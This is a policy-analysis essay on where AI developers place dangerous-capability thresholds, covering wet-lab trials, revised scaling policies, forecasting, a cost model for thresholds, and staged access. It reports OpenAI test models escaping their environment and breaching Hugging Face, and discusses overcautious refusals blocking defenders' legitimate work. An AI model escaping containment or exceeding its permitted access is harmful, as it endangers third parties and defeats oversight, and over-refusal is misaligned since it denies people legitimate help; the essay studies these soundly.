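A model that answers questions about laboratory work may still be little help to a beginner doing that work. Wet-lab trials test this directly by having people with and without AI attempt real procedures. Hong and colleagues published one such randomised trial in February 2026, with 153 novices. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the full series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who could not.

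If the two groups were about the same size, that is four people against five. A trial this small would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the models had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%. Detecting a doubling would take roughly 630 people, and detecting a 1.4-fold increase about 3,300.

A later analysis of the trial combined results from the individual tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around that estimate included the possibility of no effect. If the estimate is right, the chance of completing three such tasks in a row could be 2.7 times as high, although the trial's completion figures show no such rise.

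It isn't clear what result would have settled the matter, because CB-1 requires "significant" help and the policy doesn't define that word with a number. Some people would call a 1.4-fold gain significant for a weapon that could kill thousands, while others would point out that about 19 in 20 novices failed with the models' help.

The models in the trial also dated from mid-2025, so developers had released stronger ones before the results appeared. Anthropic, which had supported an extensive wet-lab trial itself, likewise says these studies take so long that better models are available by the time they finish. If capability doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for security tasks, a trial that took eight months from first experiment to publication would describe models about a third as capable as the newest ones. A larger trial would give more precise results but would probably take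 longer.

### Thresholds that changed

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It changed several of its preset levels and rules before any model had clearly reached them.

| Set in advance | Later change |
|---|---|
| A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own triggers ASL-3 (2023) | In 2024 the ability became a prompt for more testing, because Anthropic no longer thought the levels it had first considered required ASL-3 |
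| Tests must leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute below the danger level (2023) | Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because nobody could predict the right buffer with confidence |
| Anthropic defines the tests for the next safety level before it builds models at the current one | It dropped this in 2025 because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups |
| A model can do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher (2025) | A higher threshold replaced it in February 2026 |
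| A model can greatly help expert teams develop new weapons (February 2026) | Anthropic reworded it in May 2026 |
| AI doubles the pace of AI progress (February 2026) | Anthropic reworded it in April and July 2026 |

Some of these changes are reasonable, since a company that learns an ability is less dangerous than it feared should move the threshold. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had never properly established the sixfold buffer in one field and had relied on rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was small while abilities improved smoothly, but expected it might need real forecasts later.

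The threshold for automated research is harder to defend. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling out that ability was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with roughly what had been the next level up, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

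Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain one incentive behind such changes. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a high threshold had been reached, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause in development. The new version removes the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund disliked this at first but came to think that admitting the constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honor. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy already contained an exception for cases where competitors did not take similar precautions.

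The company that names a level also runs the tests, judges the result and pays for the safeguards, so its declaration that a model has not reached the level is weaker evidence about H when those safeguards would have been expensive. Anthropic did act early on ASL-3, but it could afford the safeguards.

The replacement threshold, which concerns the pace of AI progress as a whole, has also caused problems. Suppose more computing power and better methods each improve models threefold a year, for a total gain of ninefold. Doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. Now suppose growth in computing power stops, but AI doing research doubles the progress in methods, from threefold to ninefold. The total is still ninefold. Under the July wording, a model that did this would not cross the threshold, because progress as a whole had not sped up. Anthropic explains that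 the threshold should capture the start of runaway improvement, and concedes that this has proved hard to define.

In September, Anthropic reported that its measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. An outside review by METR (2026) found significant gaps in Anthropic's earlier argument, made in February, that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found that the argument did not adequately support this conclusion, though the risk may still have been very low.

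According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version of the CB-2 threshold described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the May version requires a model to stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. However, a model that made an expert team much faster but could not stand in for such a specialist might meet the earlier threshold but not the May one.

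Williams and Freund note that in version 3.0 Anthropic also removed the references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal threshold. They suggest that the company may have come to see cyberattacks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Within months, it was withholding Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber abilities.

### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework did set formal levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, its later *Path to Astra*, and news reports from August and September show when OpenAI applied these labels in 2026.

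| Date | What OpenAI said or did | Days until the next step |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Treated a newly launched model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High, as a precaution | 183 |
| August 7 | Said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach Critical | 25 |
| September 1 | Named GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical | 2 |
| September 3 | Began releasing the model to selected customers | |

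The High label came with the model it described, so the public got no advance notice of that level. The label came in February, almost seven months before Critical, but it didn't indicate when the next level would arrive, and a reader could as easily have expected it in three years. By AISI's two estimates of the trend, the length of security tasks that models can complete doubles only about one to one and a half times in seven months. OpenAI's definitions make the two levels sound much further apart than that.

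The August statement was a more useful warning because it named a specific model before release. Its 25 days of notice gave OpenAI time to plan a restricted release, in which only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, but gave software maintainers very little time to make repairs. The pace of repairs under Project Glasswing suggests that even the whole interval between High and Critical would have been too short for most maintainers.

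OpenAI resolved its doubt about the Critical level in less than a month, while Anthropic's doubt about biology lasted at least nine months, probably partly because software exploits are easier to test than biological weapons. A tester can run an exploit against real software, see within hours whether it works, and easily repeat the test on the next model. Nobody can ethically test a biological weapon, and even the harmless laboratory tasks used instead take months.

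Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview months before OpenAI first applied the Critical label to one of its own models, which suggests that a company doesn't need a formal level to act. But nobody outside Anthropic could have known beforehand which test results would lead to a restricted release. A published level at least lets outsiders ask why a company has not acted.

### How the forecasters did

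Independent forecasters have tried to predict dangerous levels too. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe, defined as one causing more than 100,000 deaths or more than $1 trillion in damage. It also asked how the risk would change if AI could match a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about faults in laboratory procedures.

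| Group | Median yearly risk | Median if AI matches the expert team | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology experts | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 points |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.7% | 0.32 points |

These answers are closer to an estimate of H at a stated capability level than any company threshold is. The experts' estimated increase is nearly four times as large as the superforecasters', which shows how uncertain H is.

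The participants expected AI to take years to reach the level, but a model had reportedly reached it by the time the study came out. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Matching a team is harder than beating an average individual, but o3's score is high enough to make it believable that a model had reached the level.

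The forecasters may have been wrong only about timing, or they may have thought that passing the test required more practical skill than it does. In the second case, they attached their risk estimates to a stronger system than the one that passed, and the estimates would be too high for the real one. The date when a model passed the test isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. That would take evidence about what people actually manage to do with such a model, and the wet-lab trial was too small to provide it.

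The institute's expert panel also forecast a score of 14% on a coding benchmark, and a model then reached 33%. This miss alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because a median forecast should be too low about half the time, and people are more likely to discuss large misses than small ones. It would be much stronger evidence if 33% had been outside the range the panel thought likely. Still, the institute thinks recent results show that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. AISI also underestimated the security trend. Underestimating progress is more dangerous than overestimating it if it leads a company to delay its safeguards.

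### What the thresholds achieved

Thresholds can be useful even when nobody can locate them exactly. Anthropic says that its policy led it to treat safeguards as a condition of release, and that to meet the ASL-3 standard it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. It had these classifiers in place before anyone had proved that a model could help a beginner make a weapon.

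A company that acts as soon as it can't rule out danger only has to notice when its argument for safety stops working, which happens at the lower edge of the zone of ambiguity. It doesn't need to find the exact level at which danger begins. Anthropic applied this rule to biology and had safeguards in place at least nine months before it could say whether the model had needed them. The approach depends on safeguards being available and affordable. Anthropic describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, but it cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls protection against the most capable states "currently not possible".

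OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The hope that crossing a danger level would persuade other companies and governments to act together mostly went unmet. Anthropic blames its own uncertainty, which weakened its case, and a political climate that favoured competition.

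Some evidence suggests that people try to misuse the models these safeguards cover. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that some of the people involved were scientists, whom Anthropic says it blocked for using Claude in ways that could support weapons development. These cases show that the danger isn't purely theoretical, but they don't establish how far the scientists would have got, or whether they would have got as far without AI.

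The safeguards also had a large gap. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the biological classifiers did not run on traffic from Anthropic's contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap opened the same month Anthropic first activated ASL-3. Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report and downgraded the verdict it had given in February. Contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public, so the added risk may have been small. But anyone judging H from the policy alone would have assumed the filters were on.

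Anthropic has since taken precautions that were not tied to a model crossing a capability threshold. In November 2026 it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had raised its standards for starting training and that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A standard for starting training has a practical advantage over the thresholds of 2023 because the company can check whether its safeguards are ready without knowing what the next model will be able to do.

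## What does it cost to put the threshold too low or too high?

Anthropic started its ASL-3 safeguards when it could no longer rule out danger, long before anyone could show that a model was dangerous. Starting early also has drawbacks, so a developer has to decide how early to start.

A capability may lower risk up to some level and raise it beyond that. If the threshold is below that level, defenders lose protection they could have had, maintainers lose time to repair flaws before attackers get similar tools, and people may take the next warning less seriously. If the threshold is above it, attackers can use the model after it has begun to do more harm than good. No threshold rules out both mistakes while the reversal level is uncertain, but it is possible to calculate the best compromise.

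### The best compromise

Let X be the true reversal level, which nobody knows, and T the level at which the developer starts to restrict the model. Restricting early, with T below X, causes a loss of E for each point of the gap, and restricting late, with T above X, causes a loss of L for each point.

Now raise T by one small step. If X is still higher, the step saves E, and if X is already lower, the step costs L. Let F(T) be the probability that the reversal lies below T. The step is worth taking as long as E × (1 − F(T)) is greater than L × F(T), so the best threshold is where the two are equal:

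F(T) = E / (E + L)

(A newsagent can use the same rule to decide how many papers to order when an unsold copy and a missed sale cost different amounts.)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, F(T) is 1/10, so the threshold belongs where there is a 10% chance that risk has already reversed. For a bell-shaped forecast with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the threshold is about 81. If better forecasting cuts the standard deviation to 5, the threshold rises to about 94.

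The expected cost at the best threshold is (E + L) × σ × φ(z), where σ is the standard deviation, z is the number of standard deviations between T and the mean, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z.

| Cost per point of being late | Chance that the reversal is below T | T if σ = 15 | Expected cost | T if σ = 5 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 50% | 100 | 12E | 100 | 4E |
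| 3E | 25% | 90 | 19E | 97 | 6E |
| 9E | 10% | 81 | 26E | 94 | 9E |
| 99E | 1% | 65 | 40E | 88 | 13E |

With L = 9E, the better forecast cuts the expected cost from about 26E to 9E, and that reduction is the forecast's value. The expected cost is proportional to σ, so each point by which research reduces σ lowers it by about 1.75E. With the wider forecast, a developer who ignored the difference between the two costs and put the threshold at the mean would face an expected cost of 60E.

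A well-placed threshold will usually seem to have been set too low. If there is a 10% chance that the reversal lies below T, there is a 90% chance that a model reaching T will do so before risk has reversed. If a developer had such thresholds for three unrelated dangers, there would be a 73% chance that all three triggered safeguards too early. Observers could easily conclude that the developer had raised three false alarms, even though every threshold was well placed.

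The calculation also depends on knowing how uncertain the forecast is. A developer who believes σ is 5 when it is really 15 will put the threshold at 94 and be late a third of the time, at an expected cost of 40E instead of 26E. Believing σ is 15 when it is really 5 raises the expected cost from 9E to 19E. The two mistakes add similar amounts, but the record gives more reason to worry about overconfidence. AISI's estimates of the trend in security tasks fell in a narrow range, and the next two models were well above it.

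### When risk rises first and falls later

In the model in which attackers and defenders search for the same flaws, better tools help attackers first and defenders later. Restrictions should end at the threshold for the later reversal. Setting this threshold too low exposes people to harm, and setting it too high withholds protection, so the two losses have switched places. If L still stands for the loss from harm, the best threshold is where F(T) = L / (E + L). With L = 9E, the developer should wait until there is a 90% chance that risk has reversed, which is at about 119 if σ is 15 and 106 if σ is 5. The safety margin is now above the estimated reversal level instead of below it.

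Some capabilities may have both reversals. If risk starts to rise at about 100 and falls back at about 140, a developer with σ = 15 should restrict models between 81 and 159. The restricted range is then 78 points wide, while the dangerous range is 40. With σ = 5, the restricted range shrinks to 53 points.

The thresholds that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have named are for tightening safeguards as capability rises. Under such a policy, restrictions would continue past a second reversal until somebody rewrote the policy. But lifting restrictions in the expectation of a second reversal would be worse if none came. That reversal could fail to come for the software flaws that Anthropic reports if maintainers keep repairing them at the rate they have so far.

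### Harm that cannot be undone, and costs that nobody knows

For convenience, the rule uses a constant loss per point of error. In the invented example from the first section, where risk is lowest at level 3, the loss grows faster than that. It is 1 unit for stopping one level early and 3 for stopping two levels early. It is 2 for going one level too far, 8 for two levels, and 17 for three. The rule therefore gives too much weight to small mistakes and too little to a large overshoot.

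It is even less suitable for irreversible harm. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, and nobody can undo a pandemic. Suppose that crossing the reversal level at all has a one-time cost K, however small the overshoot. The best threshold is then where

K × f(T) = E × (1 − F(T))

Here f(T) is the probability, per point of capability, that the reversal lies at T. If K is 1,000E, the threshold is at about 62 when σ = 15, which leaves a 0.5% chance of crossing, and at about 85 when σ = 5. The more precise forecast is still valuable, since it lets people safely use another 23 points of capability. But developers get no second attempt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with older dangerous industries, which improved their safety practices by learning from accidents.

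E and L are themselves guesses, and underestimating L is worse than overestimating it. If the developer assumes L = 9E when it is really 99E, the expected cost is 90E, which is 50E more than the 40E at the right threshold. If the developer assumes 99E when it is really 9E, the expected cost is 35E, which is only 9E more than the 26E at the right threshold. Someone who thinks 9E and 99E equally likely should use the average, 54E, which puts the threshold at about 69.

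A company may also weigh the two errors differently from everyone else, because it loses sales when it is early, while other people suffer most of the damage when it is late. A company that bears the whole of E but only a tenth of L would put the threshold at 101 instead of 81. Fines could narrow that difference, but they would have to be large. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation of a developer's own safety framework, which is little compared with the revenue from a leading model.

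### What early limits cost defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text and spam. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

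GPT-2 may well have been a false alarm. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, half as many as the smallest OpenLLaMA model that Snell and colleagues used, and the delay lasted only nine months. Still, harm from slightly cheaper spam would be hard to detect, and even a well-placed threshold produces an early alarm nine times out of ten. The delay probably sacrificed almost no protection, because GPT-2 had little defensive use. Its effect on trust is harder to estimate.

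Limits on a strong security model can do much more harm. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 partly because it expected wide access to help defenders. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and that this advantage might shrink as offensive skills improved. This nearly describes a capability approaching the point where its effect on risk reverses, although OpenAI did not estimate the protective effect.

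The next model, GPT-6 Astra, seems to have reached the point OpenAI was worried about. OpenAI reported that in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol had found flaws and parts of exploits but had not built a complete attack by itself. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws to gain full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI delayed Astra's release and limited access to these skills.

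*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who puts the delay at "a certain number of weeks". At first, only the US government and a few organisations that protect critical infrastructure could use Astra's full security skills. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that other users could ask it to review code for security but not to write exploits. The ban on writing exploits hurts defenders, who often need a working exploit to show that a flaw matters or that a repair has closed it.

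In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would also stop some legitimate work, including long tasks that seemed unrelated to security, but it didn't say how often. Even a low rate could affect many people. If one security request in a thousand is malicious and the safeguards wrongly stop 1% of the others, they block about 11 honest requests for every malicious one.

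Some evidence shows what defenders can do with access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the European Union's cyber agency used the company's models to find four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and that all four now have fixes. Poland's national response team found six in the software that runs MikroTik's network routers. It confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks it had already observed, so for those flaws, any delay would have helped active attackers. In a review that used several companies' models to check 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 findings they assessed.

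In November OpenAI gave some vetted customers a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays reports that it found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox. A search of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, covered 948 potential problems and cost $1.2 million, about $1,270 each. These results come from OpenAI, which sells the product and chose what to announce. They suggest that E is substantial but can't show how many repairs the limits on Astra delayed.

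The shortage of people to make repairs also limits E. If maintainers patch only 12 of every 100 extra flaws that defenders report, as the November figures for Anthropic's disclosures would suggest, a delay that prevents 100 reports prevents 12 repairs. Restrictions do more harm to an organisation like Mozilla that can act quickly on what a model finds.

### A breach below the highest threshold

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI published its assessment that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the High level for cybersecurity but not Critical, the highest level in its policy. That weekend, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

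Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials, spread to several internal groups of servers, and reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. The damage it found was modest, but the models' capability did not guarantee that outcome, and the company was still reviewing partner and customer data.

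OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards against severe harm before deployment for a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. The breach happened during development, so it matters which level the models had been assigned. Sol was at High, but OpenAI says that an unreleased research model of similar size, running under reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible. None of the public accounts consulted gives that model's level. It cannot have been designated Critical by September 1, when OpenAI described Astra as the first model to receive that designation.

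*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several outside experts who thought the models had met the Critical standard. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether they had. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, believed they had on a plain reading of the policy but saw room for dispute. One of the two ways to reach Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the breach may not have included the most severe kind. The other requires a new attack strategy against a hardened target, and OpenAI could dispute whether Hugging Face's data-processing systems were hardened. So people could disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold even after it had broken into a company.

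Better forecasting alone would not have prevented OpenAI's accidental breach of Hugging Face. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already indicated that leading models could carry out such an attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and escaping from their test environments. Forlini reports that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened. A threshold has to be low enough to allow for such delays, or the developer has to respond faster.

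Based on tests it ran after the breach, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. If so, the threshold was too high for internal testing even though the right safeguards existed. But extending safeguards to training takes time and computing power. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that new monitoring of the company's most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to their computing needs, one of the few published figures for the burden of acting early.

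Hugging Face also suffered from the opposite mistake. To work out what the intruder had done, its staff needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, many of which contained real attack commands. The commercial models they tried first refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. The switch also kept the stolen credentials in the records on its own systems. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the refusals delayed the work, and it says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

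### When other developers do not restrict

An open-weight model can also help attackers, which reduces the harm that other developers can prevent by restricting their own models. If attackers could do 80% of the harm with a rival's model anyway, a developer's restriction prevents only the remaining 20%, so L falls from 9E to 1.8E and the best threshold rises from 81 to about 95. If defenders can switch just as easily, E also falls by 80% and the threshold stays at 81. The effect of rivals therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders can switch more easily. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers think attackers can, because they can remove the safeguards from open-weight models while defenders wait for approved access.

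Every developer can reason this way about the others, so each company that raises its threshold gives the next a reason to raise its own. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a similar problem in experiments on climate policy. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, they report that when participants knew where the threshold was, fear of crossing it made collective action to avoid it almost certain. This held even when participants were unsure how bad crossing would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was.

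An invented example shows why. Five countries must together cut emissions enough to avoid a disaster that would cost each of them 100, and each unit of cuts costs 2. If everyone knows that 150 units are enough, each country can cut 30 units at a cost of 60. No country gains by dropping out, because the disaster would then follow and cost it 100.

Suppose instead that the required amount could be anything from 100 to 200, with equal probability. Within that range, each extra unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This is worth 1 to the country that pays 2 for it, and 5 to the group. Every country would like the others to make the cuts, so nobody does, even though all five would be better off if each paid 80 to be completely safe. If the range is only 40 units wide, from 130 to 170, each unit is worth 2.5 to the country that pays for it, and cooperation can survive. In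 general, a country has reason to continue as long as

loss from disaster / width of the range > cost of one unit

In the example, cooperation fails once the range is wider than 50 units. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) sets out the theory behind such a dividing line and tests it in the laboratory. The theory predicts that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty is small and fails when it is large.

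If the same holds for AI developers, a small improvement in forecasting could have a large effect if it moves the uncertainty across the dividing line, and otherwise almost none. The expected-cost rule doesn't include this effect because it applies to each developer separately. The experiments are also consistent with Anthropic's complaint that its own uncertainty weakened the case for joint action.

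The comparison with climate is imperfect because the least careful developer could cause an AI disaster alone, whereas climate damage depends on everyone's combined emissions. If a developer has four rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of showing restraint, all four do so only 41% of the time, and in the other cases the developer's own restraint may achieve little. The number of companies able to build a dangerous model could then matter as much as the accuracy of the threshold. But a handful of companies can talk to one another and watch what the others release, which should make cooperation easier than it is among strangers in a laboratory experiment.

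### Margins and staged access

The simplest response to uncertainty is a safety margin. With L = 9E, the right margin is 1.28 standard deviations, which is 19 points when σ is 15 and 6 points when σ is 5. A fixed margin, like the sixfold buffer that Anthropic once used, is therefore right for only one value of σ. If tests also understate a model's capability by 5 points, safeguards should start at a measured level of 76 instead of 81.

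OpenAI applied a margin of this kind to GPT-5.6 Sol. It judged the model below Critical but released it in phases with stronger safeguards, because it recognised that no set of benchmarks could cover every way of using the model or combining it with other tools. The company never said how large the margin was meant to be.

To work out a margin, a developer needs to have decided how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company received less than 25% for defining its tolerance for risk. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. The overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, so much of the gap is not due to a lack of known methods. (The scores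 measure what companies have written down, and some may do more than they promise.)

Staged access gives different groups different thresholds. For example, vetted defenders might account for three quarters of the benefit lost by setting the threshold too low, while giving them access might create only a small part of the harm from setting it too high.

| Group | Cost per point of being early | Cost per point of being late | Best threshold | Expected cost |
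|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with one threshold | E | 9E | 81 | 26E |
| Vetted defenders | 0.75E | 0.25E | 110 | 5E |
| Everyone else | 0.25E | 8.75E | 71 | 9E |

With two thresholds, the total expected cost is about 13E, half the cost with one. To get the same result with a single threshold, forecasters would have to cut σ from 15 to less than 8. The public faces limits earlier than it would under a single threshold, and defenders face them much later. Two thresholds help only if the vetting works, since a defender's account in the wrong hands has the same L as anyone else's.

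OpenAI's Daybreak programme resembles this arrangement. The company's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access above the public one. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen security requests, and Daybreak Red offers a version of the model that OpenAI trained to refuse less often. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced that version in August, after many defenders met high refusal rates across the leading models. Such a programme helps only those who join before they need it. It may also miss small projects whose volunteers don't have time to apply, even though much other software depends on them.

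### Reviews and limits on risk itself

A developer can start with a low threshold and raise it as evidence arrives. If the first forecast has σ = 15 and a later test has an independent error of about 5.3 points, combining the two gives σ = 5. If the test also confirms the mean, the threshold can move from 81 to 94. Most of the harm from starting too low then lasts only until the review.

The danger is that a company will raise the threshold because a model has reached it. Five increases of 3 points without new evidence would take the threshold from 81 to 96 and the chance of being late from 10% to 39%, though no single increase would look reckless. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began revising its Preparedness Framework as its models approached the critical levels in it. OpenAI presented the revision as part of a general tightening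 of its standards, and it did add monitoring and start safeguards earlier in development. Outsiders could check this claim more easily if OpenAI also published each new model's results under the old wording.

Regulators could also set a limit on risk directly. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. For nuclear plants in the UK, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A similar range for AI would let a regulator require more work on a doubtful case without claiming to know exactly where danger begins.

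A company that sets such a limit in advance has less room to decide that whatever risk its new model carries is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues warn that it also gains a reason to produce low estimates, and that AI risk estimates are still very unreliable. For example, if the limit were 1 extra percentage point of yearly risk of biological catastrophe, a model that matched a top virology team would fail by the biology experts' median forecast but pass easily by the superforecasters'. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. A developer who wanted to find a reversal would still have to estimate the protective effect separately.

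The European Union already regulates some of this. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The Code asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. It also asks them to judge whether a risk is acceptable using a safety margin that allows for tests failing to bring out everything a model can do. The company chooses the size of the margin, so it could comply with 6 points or 19. The AI Office would need the company's estimates of σ, E and L to tell which was right.
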